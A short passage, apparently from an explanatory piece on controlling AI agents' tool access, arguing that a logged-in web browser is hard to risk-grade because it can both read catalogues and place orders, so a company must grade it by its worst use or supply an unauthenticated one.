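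This wouldn't work well for tools with many uses. A web browser lets an agent read a supplier's catalogue, but also place an order on any site where the company is logged in. The company would have to grade the browser by the most dangerous thing it allows, or give the agent one that isn't logged in anywhere.
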